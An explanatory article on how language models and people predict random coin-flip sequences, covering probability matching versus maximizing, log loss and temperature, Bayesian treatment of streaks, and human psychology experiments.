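# Do language models hunt for patterns or maximize when they predict random sequences?

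## What is the task, and in what ways can it be answered?

Since the 1950s psychologists have asked people to guess the next item in a random sequence: which of two coloured lights will come on, say, or on which side of a screen a ball will appear. Researchers now set the same task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt for the purpose might read:

> I flipped a coin twenty times. The results were H H T H H H T H T H H H H T H H T T H H. The next flip was

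These twenty flips come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and each flip is independent, though the prompt mentions neither fact. Fourteen of the flips came up heads. For someone who knows how the coin works, "heads" is the best single guess for flip twenty-one, "70% heads" is the best forecast, and the sequence offers no further help. Someone who doesn't know might see a pattern in it. The sequence ends in two heads, and the seven earlier times two heads came up in a row (counting overlaps), tails followed four times. This happened by chance, but a predictor that mistook it for a rule would answer "tails".

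A language model might do any of these things, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Sequences and models

A Bernoulli sequence, such as the twenty flips, is a series of two-valued outcomes in which the probabilities stay fixed and no outcome depends on any other. In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols, so a Bernoulli sequence is a chain of order 0. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, give the example of a target that usually switches between left and right, which is a chain of order 1. A predictor must remember at least the last k outcomes to exploit a chain of order k, so anyone who suspects a pattern has a good reason to base guesses on recent outcomes.

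A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After the prompt above, "H" and "T" each get some probability, and thousands of other tokens get small amounts. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Any adjustment to the twenty flips happens while the model processes the prompt and is called in-context learning.

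The type of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### What each way of answering earns

Maximizing means always predicting the outcome that seems most likely. On the 70/30 coin, a maximizer who has learned that heads is more common predicts heads every time and is right on 70% of flips.

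Probability matching means predicting each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a matcher guesses heads on 70% of flips and tails on 30%. The guess and the coin are both heads with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both tails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the matcher is right 58% of the time. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the matcher's accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². When p is between a half and one, this is lower than p, the accuracy of always guessing heads. Psychologists became interested in this because people often match anyway.

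Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a predictor says heads on a fraction q of flips. Each flip is independent of everything the predictor has seen, so in both cases the predictor's expected accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This depends only on q, regardless of how the predictor decides when to say tails.

We therefore can't tell from accuracy or the overall share of heads whether a predictor is pattern-hunting, which means letting predictions depend on streaks or orderings that arose by chance, as if they were a rule. The simplest pattern-hunter repeats the last outcome. It predicts heads on 70% of flips, because the last flip was heads 70% of the time, and it scores 0.58, the same as a matcher who guesses heads at random 70% of the time. A predictor that follows the majority of the last three flips predicts heads on 78.4% of them, a figure that Feher da Silva and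 colleagues use to show how reliance on small samples moves choices towards matching. By the formula, it scores about 0.61.

Hunting for patterns is a mistake only when there are none. Suppose a chain switches between heads and tails with probability 0.9 at each flip. Heads comes up half the time overall, so always predicting heads is right 50% of the time, while predicting the opposite of the last flip is right 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know whether the source is a coin or a chain loses a little by looking for a pattern and sometimes gains a lot.

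The labels also overlap. "Matching" and "maximizing" describe how often a predictor names each outcome given its estimate of the odds, while "pattern-hunting" describes what that estimate depends on. A model could pick up the false rule about two heads in a row and maximize on it, so that it answers "tails" to the opening prompt every time.

### What the scoring rule rewards

Accuracy counts right guesses. Language models first learn from a different score, log loss (also known as cross-entropy): the penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives heads a probability q on the 70/30 coin, its expected loss per flip is

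−[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)].

Under log loss, the best report is 70%, because the expected loss is lowest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.611. Hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.693, and overconfidence raises it further, to 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. At q = 1 the expected loss is infinite, because the model gives tails zero probability and tails can still occur.

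Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best only by reporting what she believes. Log loss is strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster who believes 70% would do equally well by reporting 51% or 99%. Only the outcome she rates most likely affects her score. The linear score, which is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, is improper. For the coin, its expected value is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), so the best report is q = 1, even if she believes the probability is 70%.

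This is the same expression as the accuracy of a predictor that says heads a fraction q of the time. So if a developer rewards a model for each sampled answer that turns out right, the expected reward is highest when q is 1, and the model's probability stops being a forecast of the coin. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a best guess always has a higher expected score than an admission of doubt. They expect base models to be roughly calibrated, meaning that of the things to which a model gives 70%, about 70% happen, because if raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would reduce the log loss, training should already have made that change. Later training, which often uses rewards, doesn't guarantee calibration.

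Even for a base model, the guarantee is about text and applies to coins only indirectly. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a biased coin to distinguish three targets that people often confuse: how often writers would continue the sentence with "heads", how often the coin lands heads, and the answer that someone trying to be right should give, which for any coin biased towards heads is "heads" with probability 1. Minimizing log loss trains a model towards the first. The first matches the second only if the training text reports flips faithfully. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favoured heads before the prompt included any flips. A model can be well calibrated over its training text as a whole and still be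 poorly calibrated on this particular prompt.

### From a probability to a word

Suppose a model has got it right and gives heads 0.7. It still has to produce a word, and the usual method is to sample one from the next-token distribution after adjusting that distribution by a setting called temperature, T. With only two outcomes, the probability of saying heads becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

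Temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 1, odds of 7 to 3 for heads stay the same. At T = 0.5, they become 49 to 9, so the model outputs heads about 84.5% of the time. As T approaches 0, the odds grow without limit, and in the limit the model always outputs the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

| Temperature | Probability of saying heads | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
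| 2 | 0.604 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.638 |
| 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.687 |
| near 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a calibrated model sampled at temperature 1 will predict heads 70% of the time, which is matching. With greedy decoding, the same model will always predict heads, which is maximizing, even though its weights and its estimate of the coin haven't changed. Psychologists look for a reason when a person matches, because matching gets only 58% of predictions right on average, while maximizing gets 70%. If a language model matches at temperature 1, the sampling method alone may explain it.

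The formula applies cleanly only when the answer is a single token that directly follows the prompt. A reasoning model samples hundreds of tokens before it answers, and that text may already have determined the choice ("heads is more likely, so I choose heads"). Temperature then affects the reasoning as well, so the table no longer predicts the result. Some commercial interfaces also don't let researchers set the temperature. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) wanted to run all his models at temperature 1 but had to use the provider's default for those interfaces.

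### Three questions that the evidence has to answer

"Does the model match?" thus combines three things that can vary separately: the probability the model assigns to the next outcome; whether that probability depends on chance features of the order, such as a streak at the end; and the rule that turns the probability into a choice. The first and last are easy to confuse. A model that wrongly assigns heads a probability of 0.6 and samples at temperature 0.5 will say heads 69% of the time, which looks like accurate matching to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

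Experimenters have four main ways of getting at these, and none of them covers everything.

The most direct way to get a model's answer is to read its token probabilities. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and looked up the probability of each outcome as the continuation. Where a model splits "tails" into two tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities. They then divided each outcome's probability by the sum of the two, so a model that gives 0.042 to heads and 0.018 to tails is scored as giving heads 0.70. Some earlier work exponentiated the probabilities before dividing, which would give heads 0.51 in the same example and make a biased forecast look like indifference. The combined probability of the two answers also matters. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, interpret a reading only if the admissible answers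 together have at least 0.3 of the total probability.

An experimenter can use token probabilities to answer the first question and, with a little more work, the second. Fourteen heads and six tails can come in 38,760 different orders. If the order carries no information, a coherent predictor should give the same forecast for all of them, a requirement that *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies to language models. An experimenter can therefore shuffle the flips, keep the counts, and see whether the probability changes. Some change is excusable if the predictor lacks the information that the flips are independent. A change could also come from extra weight on recent flips or from the false rule about two heads in a row, so a good experiment varies these separately. The main drawback is that many closed models don't expose their token probabilities.

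A token probability can't show how much evidence it is based on. Li and colleagues point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more than the second. To measure this, they add the same new flips to different prompts and see how far each forecast shifts.

The second method is repeated forced choice, which asks the same question many times in fresh conversations and counts the answers. The coin prompts in *BayesBench* (2026) tell the model that it is predicting a coin "with an unknown bias" and that it must answer only A or B. A stands for heads in some runs and tails in others, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a prediction about the coin. Foster used twelve versions of each question, varying both the letters and the order of the options. In one symmetric game,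 where a player should choose each action half the time, the model Gemma 4 split its choices exactly evenly across the twelve versions, but only because it picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. If the order had been fixed, it would have picked the same action every time, and Foster would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Precise estimates also require many replies. The margin of error around a share of one half is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and about nine with 120.

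Forced choices show the output of the choice rule, but they reveal the rule itself only if one knows the probability the model assigns to each answer. A model that outputs heads 100 times out of 100 may assign heads a probability of 0.55 and decode greedily, or assign it 0.999 and sample. Separating repeated answers to one sequence from answers across many sequences helps a great deal, because pooled shares, though easiest to report, hide the difference between sampling and copying the last flip. A model that samples with a 0.7 probability of heads outputs heads on about 70% of calls for any given sequence, whereas a model that copies the last flip gives the same answer every time to one sequence and can reach 70% only when the experimenter pools many sequences.

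The third method is to have the model generate a sequence of flips or choices, each of which becomes part of the context for the next. This reveals dependence on order that single answers miss, though the order is now partly the model's own doing. Foster had models make ten choices in a row, with instructions to pick each of two options with probability one half and with their earlier choices in view. Five of the six models ended up with shares between 49% and 55%, but they switched options on 80 to 99% of consecutive choices, where independent draws would switch on about half. The shares alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that these models could flip a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's runs contained exactly five of each option, which chance would produce in about twelve.

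Finally, researchers can ask the model in words for an estimate or an explanation. This is easy and works on any chatbot, but the answer often differs from the model's behaviour. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It produced A in all 200 calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The prompt had supplied those numbers, so this tested whether the model could repeat a probability more than whether it could infer one. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, giving models a record of 64 flips without stating the bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads as the next outcome followed the share of heads in the record fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 would be perfect. But when they asked their three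 smallest models, including Llama, how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the slopes were only 0.02 to 0.32. For those models, at least, a stated estimate is not a reliable measure of the probability they assign to the next token.

Explanations can instead suggest what choice rule a model follows. Foster read a sample of replies from his matching game and found that some models worked out the correct random mixture and then abandoned it, one of them after writing "But since I have to pick one". An easy way to test such a suggestion is to reword the prompt so that the model no longer has to pick one.

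## What would an ideal learner conclude from a streak?

To judge whether a predictor has made too much of a streak, we need to know how much the streak was worth. Statisticians usually set that standard with an ideal Bayesian learner. She starts with a prior, which spreads her belief over the sources that might have produced the sequence, updates it by Bayes' rule after each flip, and forecasts with the result. Suppose she sees these ten flips:

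> H H H H H T T H H H

Eight of the ten flips are heads, the first five and the last three. The learner's forecast for the eleventh flip depends on what she thinks the source might be.

### If the flips are independent

Suppose first that she is sure the flips are independent but knows nothing about the coin's bias, p, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For a given p, any particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability p^h (1 − p)^t. Averaged over the prior, this comes to

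∫ p^h (1 − p)^t dp = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. To get the probability that the next flip is heads, she divides the marginal likelihood of the sequence with one more head by that of the sequence so far. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

This is the posterior predictive of the Beta-Bernoulli model, where "Beta" refers to the prior, since the uniform distribution is a Beta distribution. In effect, the learner adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. For the ten flips above, she assigns heads a probability of 9/12, or 0.75.

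Only the counts enter the formula. Eight heads and two tails can come in 45 orders, and all of them give a forecast of 0.75, because p⁸(1 − p)² is the same for every order. A learner with a different prior also ignores the order, though her forecast changes. If she starts out fairly sure that the coin is fair, as if she had already seen fifty heads and fifty tails, she forecasts 58/110, or about 0.53.

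Streaks are also more common than most people expect. Twenty flips of a fair coin contain a run of five or more of the same side about 46% of the time. Each of the nineteen flips after the first is equally likely to repeat the previous result or switch, which gives 524,288 possible sequences of repeats and switches. A run of five flips is four repeats in a row, and 240,335 of those sequences contain one. Ten fair flips contain such a run about 22% of the time. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, twenty flips contain five heads in a row about 73% of the time.

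### If earlier flips might matter

Now suppose the learner thinks the source is a first-order Markov chain. She uses the same formula to estimate the probability of heads after heads and the probability of heads after tails. Seven of the flips came straight after a head, and six of those seven were heads. The last flip was a head, so she forecasts heads with probability (6 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 7/9, or about 0.78.

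She could also condition on the last two, three, or four flips. In the table below, "context" means the preceding flips on which each model bases its forecast, and "smoothed" means with the imaginary head and tail added. The marginal likelihoods assign probability one half to any flip with too few flips before it to form a context.

| Order | Current context | Heads after it so far | Raw estimate | Smoothed estimate | Marginal likelihood |
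|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1/495 |
| 1 | H | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1/672 |
| 2 | HH | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1/960 |
| 3 | HHH | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1/1536 |
| 4 | THHH | 0 of 0 | none | 0.50 | 1/1536 |

The number of observations per context falls quickly as the order of the chain rises. A two-valued chain of order k has 2^k contexts, each with its own probability to estimate, but n flips provide only n − k observations. At order 2, the ten flips provide eight observations for four contexts. Five are for HH, which leaves one each for HT, TT and TH. The raw estimate after HT is therefore that tails is certain, based on a single observation. At order 4, the current context, THHH, has not occurred before, so raw counts give no forecast.

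The longer context still looks better if we judge by fit alone. With every estimate set to its raw value, the second-order chain gives these ten flips a probability of about 1 in 49, while the best-fitting coin gives them 1 in 149. This is overfitting, because the chain's extra parameters are fitted to chance patterns in the flips.

The marginal likelihood avoids this because it averages over all possible values of a model's parameters, while the raw fit uses only the best-fitting values. For the coin it is 8! 2!/11!, or 1/495. For the first-order chain it is the product of 1/2 for the first flip, 6! 1!/8! for the flips after heads, and 1! 1!/3! for the flips after tails, which is 1/672. The data favour the coin by about 1.36 to 1. If the learner began with even odds, she now gives 58% to the coin and 42% to the chain. Averaging their forecasts with those weights gives a probability of 0.76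 for heads.

In *Inferring Markov Chains*, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler work out this comparison for chains of any order. They describe it as having a natural Occam's razor, since it tends to favour smaller models even when the prior treats all orders alike. They also note that a learner can weight each order by its probability instead of choosing one. (With equal prior weight on all five orders in the table, the forecast is 0.71.) When they applied the method to a first-order chain in which one symbol never occurs twice in a row, it favoured the right order given enough data, but with up to about a hundred symbols there was some risk of choosing too high an order. A prior that penalized each extra parameter removed that risk, but the method then needed more data to select a higher order.

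### Smoothing and backing off

The imaginary head and tail are an example of add-α smoothing, a standard remedy in classical statistics for small counts. If heads followed a context c times out of m, the estimate is

(c + α) / (m + 2α).

Setting α = 0 gives the raw share, and α = 1 gives the formula used above. Larger values pull the forecast closer to one half. Tails followed HT the only time it had occurred before, so the forecast of tails after HT is 100% with α = 0 and 67% with α = 1.

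One half is a poor default when the sequence is mostly heads. The fourth-order estimate in the table is 0.50 only because THHH is new, although the learner has good evidence that heads is common. The usual solution is to back off, which means using a shorter context when the longer one is rare or unseen. In a gradual version, each estimate starts from the one for the next shorter context instead of from one half. If that shorter estimate counts for as much as two flips, the forecasts for orders 0 to 4 become 0.75, 0.83, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.72. The last two are equal because THHH is unseen, so the fourth-order forecast is the same as the third-order one.

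By the same reasoning, an ideal learner would not follow the false rule in the coin prompt at the start, where tails had followed two heads four times out of seven. Add-one smoothing alone would still favour tails, putting heads at 4/9. But the marginal likelihoods of those twenty flips favour a plain coin over a second-order chain by about 2.5 to 1, so a learner who began with even odds between the two would forecast heads at 0.61.

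### Can the sequence show that it has a memory?

A learner who doubts that the flips are independent will probably look at what followed earlier streaks, but this can mislead them in short sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that in a finite series of independent flips, the share of heads among the flips that follow a streak of heads is, on average, lower than the coin's probability of heads.

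Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. In six of the eight possible sequences, at least one head is followed by another flip. Among the flips that follow a head, the share of heads is 0 in THT, HTT and HTH, 1/2 in HHT, and 1 in THH and HHH. The average of these six shares is 5/12 rather than 1/2. The bias is larger for longer streaks. In a hundred fair flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35.

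The coin has no such tendency. Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, explains that the low figure comes from giving every sequence the same weight, however many heads it contains. The six sequences above include eight heads with a flip after them, and exactly four of those flips are heads. HHT and HHH supply two cases each but count no more than the sequences that supply one. So the result is no reason to bet on tails after a run of heads, which would be the gambler's fallacy. But if a researcher testing a language model computed this share for each short sequence the model generated, and then averaged the shares, even a perfect random generator would seem to avoid streaks.

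Researchers can solve this problem with a permutation test, in which they recompute the same statistic on shuffled versions of the sequence and check how unusual the original is among them. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, recommend such tests because the shuffled versions carry the same bias as the original. In the example, 10 of the 45 possible orders of the ten flips switch sides at most twice, so the original's two switches are not unusual, though they may look streaky.

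Ten flips can't establish that the flips are independent, because they would be unlikely to reveal a dependence if there were one. Suppose each flip repeats the previous outcome 60% of the time, which is a strong dependence for a coin. By Ritzwoller and Romano's approximation, a test at the 5% level needs about 155 flips to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and with 100 flips the chance is about 64%. Tests that look only at longer streaks have less data to use. For a fair coin, each flip added to k doubles the variance of the difference between the share of heads after k heads and the share after k tails. Ritzwoller and Romano examined four controlled experiments on whether basketball players shoot in streaks and concluded that all four were too small to detect a realistic amount of streakiness that sets in after three consecutive hits or misses.

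Even with a real coin, each outcome can depend slightly on the last if people flip the coin in a certain way. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people, and the coin landed on the side it started from 50.8% of the time. Within a series, each flip started from the side on which the last one had landed, so the outcomes formed a very weak first-order chain. By the same approximation, it takes around 25,000 flips to detect a dependence of that size, so a learner who saw only twenty would do better to rely on what she already knew about coins.

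### When following a streak is right

The coin formula also assumes that the bias never changes. If someone may have swapped the coin partway through, recent flips predict the next flip better than old ones do, so a run of heads at the end should get extra weight.

Yu and Cohen's *Sequential effects* compares two Bayesian learners that estimate how often a sequence repeats its last outcome. The first assumes that this rate is fixed. The second assumes that before each trial the rate has a probability of 1 − α of being redrawn at random. On a truly random sequence, the first learner's estimate gradually settles, while the second's keeps shifting with every chance run, however long the sequence gets. The second learner's exact calculation is laborious, but Yu and Cohen show that it can be closely approximated by multiplying the weight of every earlier observation by a constant, roughly two-thirds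 of α, each time a new one arrives. Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016), in *Human Inferences about Sequences*, apply the idea to a chain whose transition probabilities may change, and there too the learner's expectations depend on the order of the observations.

This factor is the recency discount, γ. With γ = 1, every flip counts equally, and the forecast after the ten flips is 0.75 whatever their order. With γ = 0.8, the latest flip counts as 1, the one before as 0.8, the one before that as 0.64, and so on. If the imaginary head and tail keep their full weight, the forecast for HHHHHTTHHH is 0.70. It would be 0.80 if the two tails had come first and 0.57 if they had come last. The flips' weights never add up to more than five, so even after thousands of flips this learner forecasts as if she had seen at most five.

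Giving older flips less weight wastes evidence if the coin is fixed, but it may be close to the best a learner can do if the coin changes. This discounting doesn't prove that a predictor assumes change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* proposes that maintaining precise beliefs takes people mental effort, so older observations fade even when the source is fixed.

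Whether pattern-hunting is an error therefore depends on the learner's prior. A learner who starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of independent flips over a first-order chain ends up at about 134 to 1 after the ten flips, so she is right to ignore their order. If she knows that the flips come from a machine whose next output depends on its last, she should drop the coin model and forecast 7/9. For a language model, the wording of the prompt supplies part of the prior. "I flipped a coin" is strong evidence of independence, much stronger than a bare list of Hs and Ts.

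Even with a bare list, some responses are hard to defend. A learner who is certain of tails after HT because it happened once must have been nearly sure beforehand that the last two flips determine the next. The ten flips contradict that, because HH was followed by heads four times and by tails once.

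## What do people and animals do with random sequences?

Most adults who predict a 70/30 sequence soon learn which outcome is more common, but still predict the other one about a quarter of the time. An ideal learner who assumed the trials were independent would stop predicting the less common outcome. Psychologists still disagree about why people don't, partly because several quite different habits produce nearly the same choice rate.

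### The standard experiment

Feher da Silva and colleagues ran a typical version of the experiment with 84 young adults. On each of 300 trials, a participant guessed whether a black ball would appear in the left or right square on a screen, and then saw where it appeared. The ball had a 0.7 probability of appearing on one particular side throughout, but the experimenters didn't tell participants how they generated the sequence. A correct guess earned a point, or five cents for the twelve participants who played for money, and a wrong guess earned nothing.

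Participants at first chose the two sides about equally often. Over the last hundred trials they chose the more common side 77% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points across participants. That rate gives an expected accuracy of about 61%, which is slightly above exact matching (58%) and well below maximizing (70%).

"Probability matching" is therefore a loose name for what people do, and some psychologists call rates between matching and maximizing "over-matching". DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, treat such rates as a blend of the two, so someone who picks a 70% option 85% of the time is half matching and half maximizing. Their participants played hide-and-seek against a simulated child, and the screen showed how likely the child was to use each room. With two rooms, one of them 70% likely,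 any rate from 70% to 100% fits some blend, so a good fit is weak evidence. But blends also fitted people's choices well in games with up to seven rooms. The good fit doesn't explain what causes people to choose this way.

### Are people looking for a pattern?

On this account, matching is a side effect of searching for a pattern. Someone who has worked out a sequence's pattern predicts each outcome exactly as often as it occurs, because every prediction is right. Someone who is still trying out patterns tends to predict the outcomes in similar proportions, but is right less often.

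Feher da Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wolford and colleagues made a sequence look more random to people, although the change actually made it less random. Participants then chose the more common outcome more often. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) cites seven studies in which people maximized more when experimenters told or showed them that the sequence was random.

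Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, gave the same people sequences with and without a pattern. The pattern was a repeating string of twelve outcomes, such as 001010001100. This string has eight 0s and four 1s, so a person who always predicts 0 gets two-thirds right. A person who has learned the string can get everything right by remembering the last five outcomes. Four aren't enough, because 1000 comes before a 0 at one point in the cycle and before a 1 at another. People who had matched when there was no pattern were more likely to find the pattern when there was one.

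Gaissmaier and Schooler thought that some matchers seemed to be following a simple rule instead of searching for patterns. The rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, is to repeat a guess after it succeeds and switch after it fails. With two outcomes, this means predicting whatever happened last. In one of their two experiments, the people who did this tended to have low working memory capacity.

Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, replicated the link between matching and finding patterns, and found no credible link between matching and intelligence, memory capacity or thinking style. Gaissmaier and Schooler cite earlier studies in which a distracting verbal memory task made people maximize more, presumably because it left them less capacity to search for patterns. But Saldana and colleagues cite a preregistered 2019 replication in which distraction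 did not reduce matching.

A habit of searching for patterns could be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy on random sequences. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, point out that if one outcome occurs two-thirds of the time, finding a pattern raises accuracy from 67% to 100%, while matching when there is no pattern lowers it only from 67% to 56%. They evolved populations of small neural networks for 1,000 generations on repeating strings, then tested them on shuffled sequences. Networks that had learned their string matched on the shuffled sequence. Networks whose string was too long to learn predicted the more common digit nearly every time, and so did better on the shuffled sequence. However, each network had evolved on only one string and had never been given a random sequence, so it had no chance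 to learn when searching is pointless, whereas people presumably do.

Maximizing also doesn't always mean that someone has recognized a random sequence. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell gave 81 individuals and 27 groups of three people 288 random trials and 288 patterned ones, and paid each person two cents for each right guess. The groups did as well as the best individuals on the random trials, but no better than the average individual on the patterned trials. Recordings of the groups' discussions help explain the result on the patterned trials. Members of nine groups said that any pattern would be too complex or take too much effort to find, and groups that missed the pattern tended to accept maximizing as good enough.

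### Are they taking a shortcut?

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether people still match when they can't look for a pattern. They told 120 students that a computer was drawing marbles at random from a bag of red and green ones and putting each marble back. The first forty draws gave thirty marbles of one colour, say green, and ten of the other. The students then guessed the colours of twenty more draws, earning 50 cents for each right guess, with no feedback between guesses. On average, always guessing green is right 75% of the time and earns $7.50, while matching is right 62.5% of the time and earns $6.25.

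Half the students saw the first forty draws one by one, and the other half learned only the totals. Similarly, half guessed marble by marble, and the rest only said how many of the twenty draws they would call green. Students who learned and gave only totals could not see or use a pattern. If people match because they are searching for patterns, and search only when it could help, these students should have matched less than the others, but Koehler and James found no such difference. Of the 102 students whose data they analysed, 46 guessed green in exactly the proportion they believed was in the bag, and only 14 guessed green every time.

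In a second study, with imaginary payments, students were told everything that was in the bag. Of the 121 students, 46 matched its proportions exactly, and 24 of those 46 worked only with totals. Pattern search can't easily explain why those 24 matched.

Koehler and James think people match because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When they have to decide how many times to guess green, they work out how many green marbles to expect, and "fifteen out of twenty" comes to mind at once. They need to think longer to see that maximizing, or guessing green all twenty times, would earn more. When Koehler and James later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 people in the first study who had matched exactly said maximizing would earn more. Only one of the 14 maximizers said matching would.

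Other evidence suggests that reflection helps people maximize. Koehler and James cite West and Stanovich, who found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to maximize, and studies in which people maximized more when experimenters asked them to think like a statistician or to advise someone else. In *Banking on a Bad Bet*, James and Koehler tied matching to expectations about a whole series of events. People matched less when they guessed the outcomes of ten different games of chance than when they guessed ten spins of one spinner, probably because ten separate games don't lead people to think "seven green and three purple".

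Reflection can't fully explain why people match, though. Even when shown both strategies, 52 of the 102 students in the marble study ranked matching higher. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found in *To maximize or randomize?* that people who had taken classes in probability and statistics mixed their guesses more than others did. So did people who said they had found a pattern, although there was none.

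Each side has a good objection to the other. In a later review, Koehler and James ask why someone who is looking for a pattern wouldn't maximize until they found one. People see the outcomes whatever they guess, so maximizing would earn them more without interfering with the search. Feher da Silva and colleagues reply that most evidence for the shortcut comes from tasks like the marble bag, where people know how the outcomes arise and get no reward after each guess. Over hundreds of rewarded trials, they expect choices to become habits and the shortcut to matter less. The marble experiment shows that people can match without searching for patterns, but people who watch a ball move from side to side for 300 trials may still be searching.

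### How much does each cause contribute?

Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure this by fitting a learning model to their participants' guesses. In the model, a person keeps a score for each side in each context, where a context is the last k outcomes. Whenever a context comes up, its old scores shrink by a recency factor, and the side where the ball appears gains a point. All scores, including those for other contexts, also fade slightly on every trial through forgetting. If one side leads by D points in the current context, the person chooses it with probability

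1 / (1 + e^(−θD)).

At θ = 0 the guesses are random, and at large θ the person almost always picks the leading side. So θ works like an inverse temperature, and the paper interprets a low value as exploration.

They estimated that 85% of participants used at least one previous outcome as context, and almost none used more than two. The effects of recency and forgetting seemed small on any single trial, with typical factors of 0.96 and 0.99, but they accumulate. For someone who ignored context, the two factors would multiply to a discount of about 0.95 per trial, so all past outcomes together would never weigh more than about twenty new ones.

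The authors then simulated participants who lacked one of these habits but were otherwise the same.

| Simulated participants | Choice of the more common side, last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| With all the habits | 76% |
| Without pattern search | 82% |
| Without recency | 89% |
| Without exploration | 94% |

So most people seem to search for patterns, but searching hurts their performance less than recency or exploration does. Exploration has the largest effect in the table, but its cause is the least clear. Participants saw where the ball appeared whichever side they chose, so picking the rarer side gave them no extra information. θ measures how random their choices look once the model has accounted for everything else, and that randomness could partly reflect boredom or the shortcut that Koehler and James describe.

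### Do practice and money help?

In *A re‐examination of probability matching and rational choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy showed participants how their results compared with those of the best possible strategy, and participants moved towards maximizing. But according to Koehler and James, most of them were maximizing only after many hundreds of trials.

Practice alone seems to have less effect. Saldana and colleagues had people choose between shapes on a screen and paid them two cents for each right choice. One shape was right 70% of the time. Some versions had one other shape, and others had two, each right 15% of the time. The table classifies people by their last sixty choices, and those who chose the best shape at least 94% of the time count as maximizing.

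| Shapes | Trials | People | Maximizing | Over-matching | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 480 | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 240 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 480 | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 |

Doubling the number of trials made little difference, but adding a third shape made a large difference. Saldana and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people search for patterns, because three shapes allow many more possible patterns, so people give up the search sooner. To explain this, the shortcut account would need the further assumption that expected frequencies come to mind less easily with three outcomes.

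Money has less consistent effects. Feher da Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger rewards improved accuracy. But when Saldana and colleagues let people correct each wrong choice and still collect the payment, so that maximizing no longer earned more, people behaved much the same. Lo and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their 82 volunteers guessed 200 times which of two film stars would appear, with odds of 70/30. Some earned two virtual dollars for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, while others earned two dollars for a right guess and one for a wrong one. A wrong guess cost the first group twice as much, but they mixed their guesses more.

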